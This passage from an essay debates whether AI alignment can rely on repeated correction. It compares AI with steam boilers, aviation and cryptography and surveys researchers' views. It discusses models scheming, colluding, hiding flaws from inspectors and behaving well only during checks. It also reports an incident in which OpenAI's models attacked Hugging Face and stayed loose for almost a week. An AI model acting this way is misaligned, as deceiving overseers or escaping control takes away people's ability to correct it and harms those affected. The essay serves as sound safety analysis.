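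Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can fail many times without catastrophe. Transformer quotes him as saying that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because training costs so much, models improve slowly while they train, and progress has been very smooth. This makes a sudden takeover less likely. But a misaligned model that was helping to train its successor would not have to seize power itself, since it could pass on its aims and leave the takeover to the more capable system.

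Dalrymple launched the British programme to guarantee AI safety with proofs, but in January 2026, according to Transformer, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He had found current models better aligned than he expected, which also made him optimistic about using AI to supervise AI. This is a personal estimate, and even 5% is far above the risk that engineers accept elsewhere. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, thinks companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards for nuclear reactors.

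### Where repeated correction runs out

Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. His team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers, despite considerable effort. He thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence directly if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They can check the model's work because they know the field.

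A reader's comment under the essay raises a good objection to this plan. Human scientists catch one another's errors partly because different groups make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and it could be hidden in small decisions, such as which results to plot. Automated alignment research would then have the same problem that Dung and Mai found in combinations of safety techniques, which can share weaknesses.

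Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks that current models are pretty well aligned but that this is little evidence about the hard part of the problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he points out that researchers have so far dealt with misbehaviour they could check. He worries most about training models on long real-world projects, such as running a company, where a model scores better by gaining money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that such training would be catastrophic at 20–25%. He argues that once people can no longer check the results, developers will need a training process they trust in advance. He would test such a process on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately misaligned so that they know what a successful repair looks like. He also wants better predictions of when training will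 generalise badly.

Boaz Barak does not expect one clever idea to solve alignment. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), he recommends many layers of defence, with more effort on detecting misuse. He argues that people already align companies and software without fully understanding them, by making them meet specifications and contracts. The comparison with companies is limited, since they consist of people whose motives we partly understand and whom courts can punish.

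In early 2026, Barak judged in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough for the rising stakes. If a system's failure rate halves every year while the damage from each failure triples, then after four years the system fails one-sixteenth as often but causes about five times as much total harm. A developer who looked only at the failure rate would wrongly conclude that the system was becoming safer.

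Barak's hopes also depend on models being able to monitor one another. He thinks developers have arguably passed the point where human supervision alone can keep models safe, but that they can still make progress with this monitoring. He says it works because models do not show very significant scheming or collusion. If they became schemers, he warns, it would be hard even to measure their alignment.

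The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung object to treating alignment as a single technical problem that researchers will either solve or fail to solve, like building the first atomic bomb. Alignment comes in degrees, and deciding what a system should do is partly a social question. This is a good reason to doubt that one discovery will solve alignment, but a weaker objection to theory in general, because developers could still use a collection of local theories to predict which systems will fail and where.

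A different defence is that AI safety does not have to be scientific in the strictest sense. Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, distinguishes claims that cannot be tested like those of physics from claims that contradict science, such as perpetual motion. He accepts that predictions of existential risk cannot be tested like physics, but notes that the same is true of economics and nuclear deterrence. He also points out that strict tests would exclude good science. For example, if an object speeds up when no known force is acting on it, a physicist will sensibly suspect an unknown force before giving up Newton's first law.

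Masley makes a good case for taking an untested danger seriously, but that case doesn't justify relying on an untested reassurance. Deterrence theorists have to work with weak evidence because nobody can rerun a nuclear crisis, whereas a developer who claims that refusals will survive a month of customer-service training can check before releasing the model. His point about Newton also has a limit, because adding something unseen to a theory is respectable only when it leads to a new prediction that people can check. Astronomers explained the odd motion of Uranus by an unseen planet and found Neptune close to the predicted place in 1846. They tried the same explanation for Mercury and never found the planet. The persona account offers no such prediction when it explains a model's inconsistency by hypocrisy.

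Leike, Garriga-Alonso, Dalrymple and Barak set out these views before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records some reactions to the attack. Sam Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and said that the industry might have to pace its development. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to do so. Soares responded that it was too little, too late.

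The attack provides some evidence for each side. People discovered it and recovered, as advocates of repeated correction would expect, and it changed some minds. But the models were loose for almost a week before anyone caught them, according to a Reuters report quoted in the post. According to the post, such warnings should give people a few extra chances, though a superintelligence would try not to give any.

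### What happened in older fields

Hubinger's essay uses a scale of how hard alignment might be, drawn by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger places alignment at the steam engine level or below if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, but he doesn't think anyone has ruled out the Apollo level.

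The steam engine is the usual example of engineering that came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from a mine by 1712, and James Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson laid the foundations of thermodynamics around 1850. By then engineers had been improving the steam engine for more than a century, and the theory owed a good deal to their work.

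But thermodynamics did not make boilers safe. It was already an established science in 1865, when boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. Boilers became safer through better materials, inspections and rules, including a code that American mechanical engineers issued in 1915. A general theory can therefore leave the dangerous part of a machine unexplained. Engineers could also learn from boiler explosions because they were obvious and the industry survived them. AI failures may be harder to notice or recover from, and a model might deliberately hide its flaws from inspectors.

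Aviation had more theory from the start, though some of it was wrong. A reader who replied to Soares pointed out that the Wright brothers found much of the published aerodynamic data unreliable and collected their own. They worked out how to steer only after they had gliders good enough to practise on. Later engineers learned from crashes. When two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly changed the pressure until it cracked, which helped them trace the crashes to metal fatigue.

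Barak puts the modern rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million commercial flights. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, halving every seven and a half years. He doubts that AI developers have that long. They also lack a single measure of success like landing safely. A laboratory could not confirm such a low rate before release, since the 3/n rule would require the equivalent of 48 million flights without a fatal accident.

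The moon landing, Carlsmith's example of a first-time success, also relied on established theory, testing and rehearsal. Physicists had understood the mechanics for centuries. Three astronauts died in a ground test in 1967, and two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed almost everything except the final descent. Apollo shows that people can get a critical first attempt right when they have a reliable theory and can practise nearly every step, but developers of advanced AI may have neither advantage.

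Cryptography is the best historical match for an AI that might deceive its developers, because in both, failures can be deliberate and secret. People considered the Vigenère cipher unbreakable for about three centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it in 1863. Polish mathematicians first broke the German military's Enigma cipher in 1932, and Germany was still relying on it in 1945. The users of a broken cipher couldn't tell it from a secure one, so waiting for visible failures and correcting them would have been a very poor way to make ciphers secure.

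Cryptographers gradually added proofs. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that a message is perfectly secret if its key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali described a type of proof for more practical ciphers. They showed that anyone who could do better than guessing at which of two messages a ciphertext contains could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be intractable. The cipher is therefore secure if the problem is in fact hard.

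These proofs hold only under their assumptions. Soviet agencies reused some one-time keys in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic. In 2001, Victor Shoup found a gap in a seven-year-old security proof for a widely used encryption method. Much of the field still depends on experience. Nobody has proved that the standard cipher AES is secure, and people trust it because many experts have tried and failed to break it. Experts have known since 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data has not changed, has weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but Barak notes that many systems still used it in 2020.

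| | Visible failures? | Could people recover? | Did anyone try to cause or hide them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes | The industry could, the victims could not | No |
| Airliners | Yes | As with boilers | Rarely, apart from hijackers and bombers |
| Ciphers | Often not for years | Sometimes, but a stolen secret stays stolen | Yes |
| Current chatbots | Mostly | Mostly, so far | Users do, and models do in some tests |
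| Much more capable agents | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

AI safety researchers may find it hard to follow cryptography's example. Cryptographers could start proving things because they had precisely defined failure as an attacker guessing better than chance. Nobody has a comparable definition of harm for a general-purpose assistant.

### The facts that would decide it

The fourth premise is too strong as a claim about every AI system. Steam boilers and airliners became much safer without a single theory of safety, and chatbots can too where their failures are similar. The premise is far more convincing for a system that could hide its failures or do irreversible harm. Developers need to predict such a system's behaviour before they rely on it, though local theories might be enough for that. Nobody has yet established several of the facts that determine which kind of system developers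 are building.

One open question is how long people will be able to check a model's work. Hubinger thinks people can still understand what current models do by reading their transcripts, sometimes with help from other models. Barak thinks people can no longer keep up well enough to supervise models reliably. They may be talking about different things, since a person might be able to understand any one transcript but not review a million a day. Researchers could test how well people check a model's work by planting known errors in it and measuring how many the reviewers catch as models improve.

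The answer also depends on whether models will try to conceal misbehaviour and whether tests for it will keep working. A low rate of detected scheming supports Garriga-Alonso's view only if the detectors would have found more scheming had there been more. Researchers can test detectors on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a hidden flaw, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

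The change in capability from one generation to the next is harder to determine because it depends on the unit. If each new model can do tasks twice as long as the last, the gap grows when measured in hours but stays the same when measured in doublings. Neither unit directly measures how much worse the older model gets at spotting the newer one's mistakes, which is what a supervisor needs to know.

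Carlsmith's approach depends on whether lessons from safe cases carry over to the next, more capable model. Developers could start now to write down, before training each new model, which existing repairs they expect to last, and then publish the results. Accurate predictions over several generations would be good evidence for taking small steps. They would be weaker evidence about the first model able to recognise these checks and behave well only during them.
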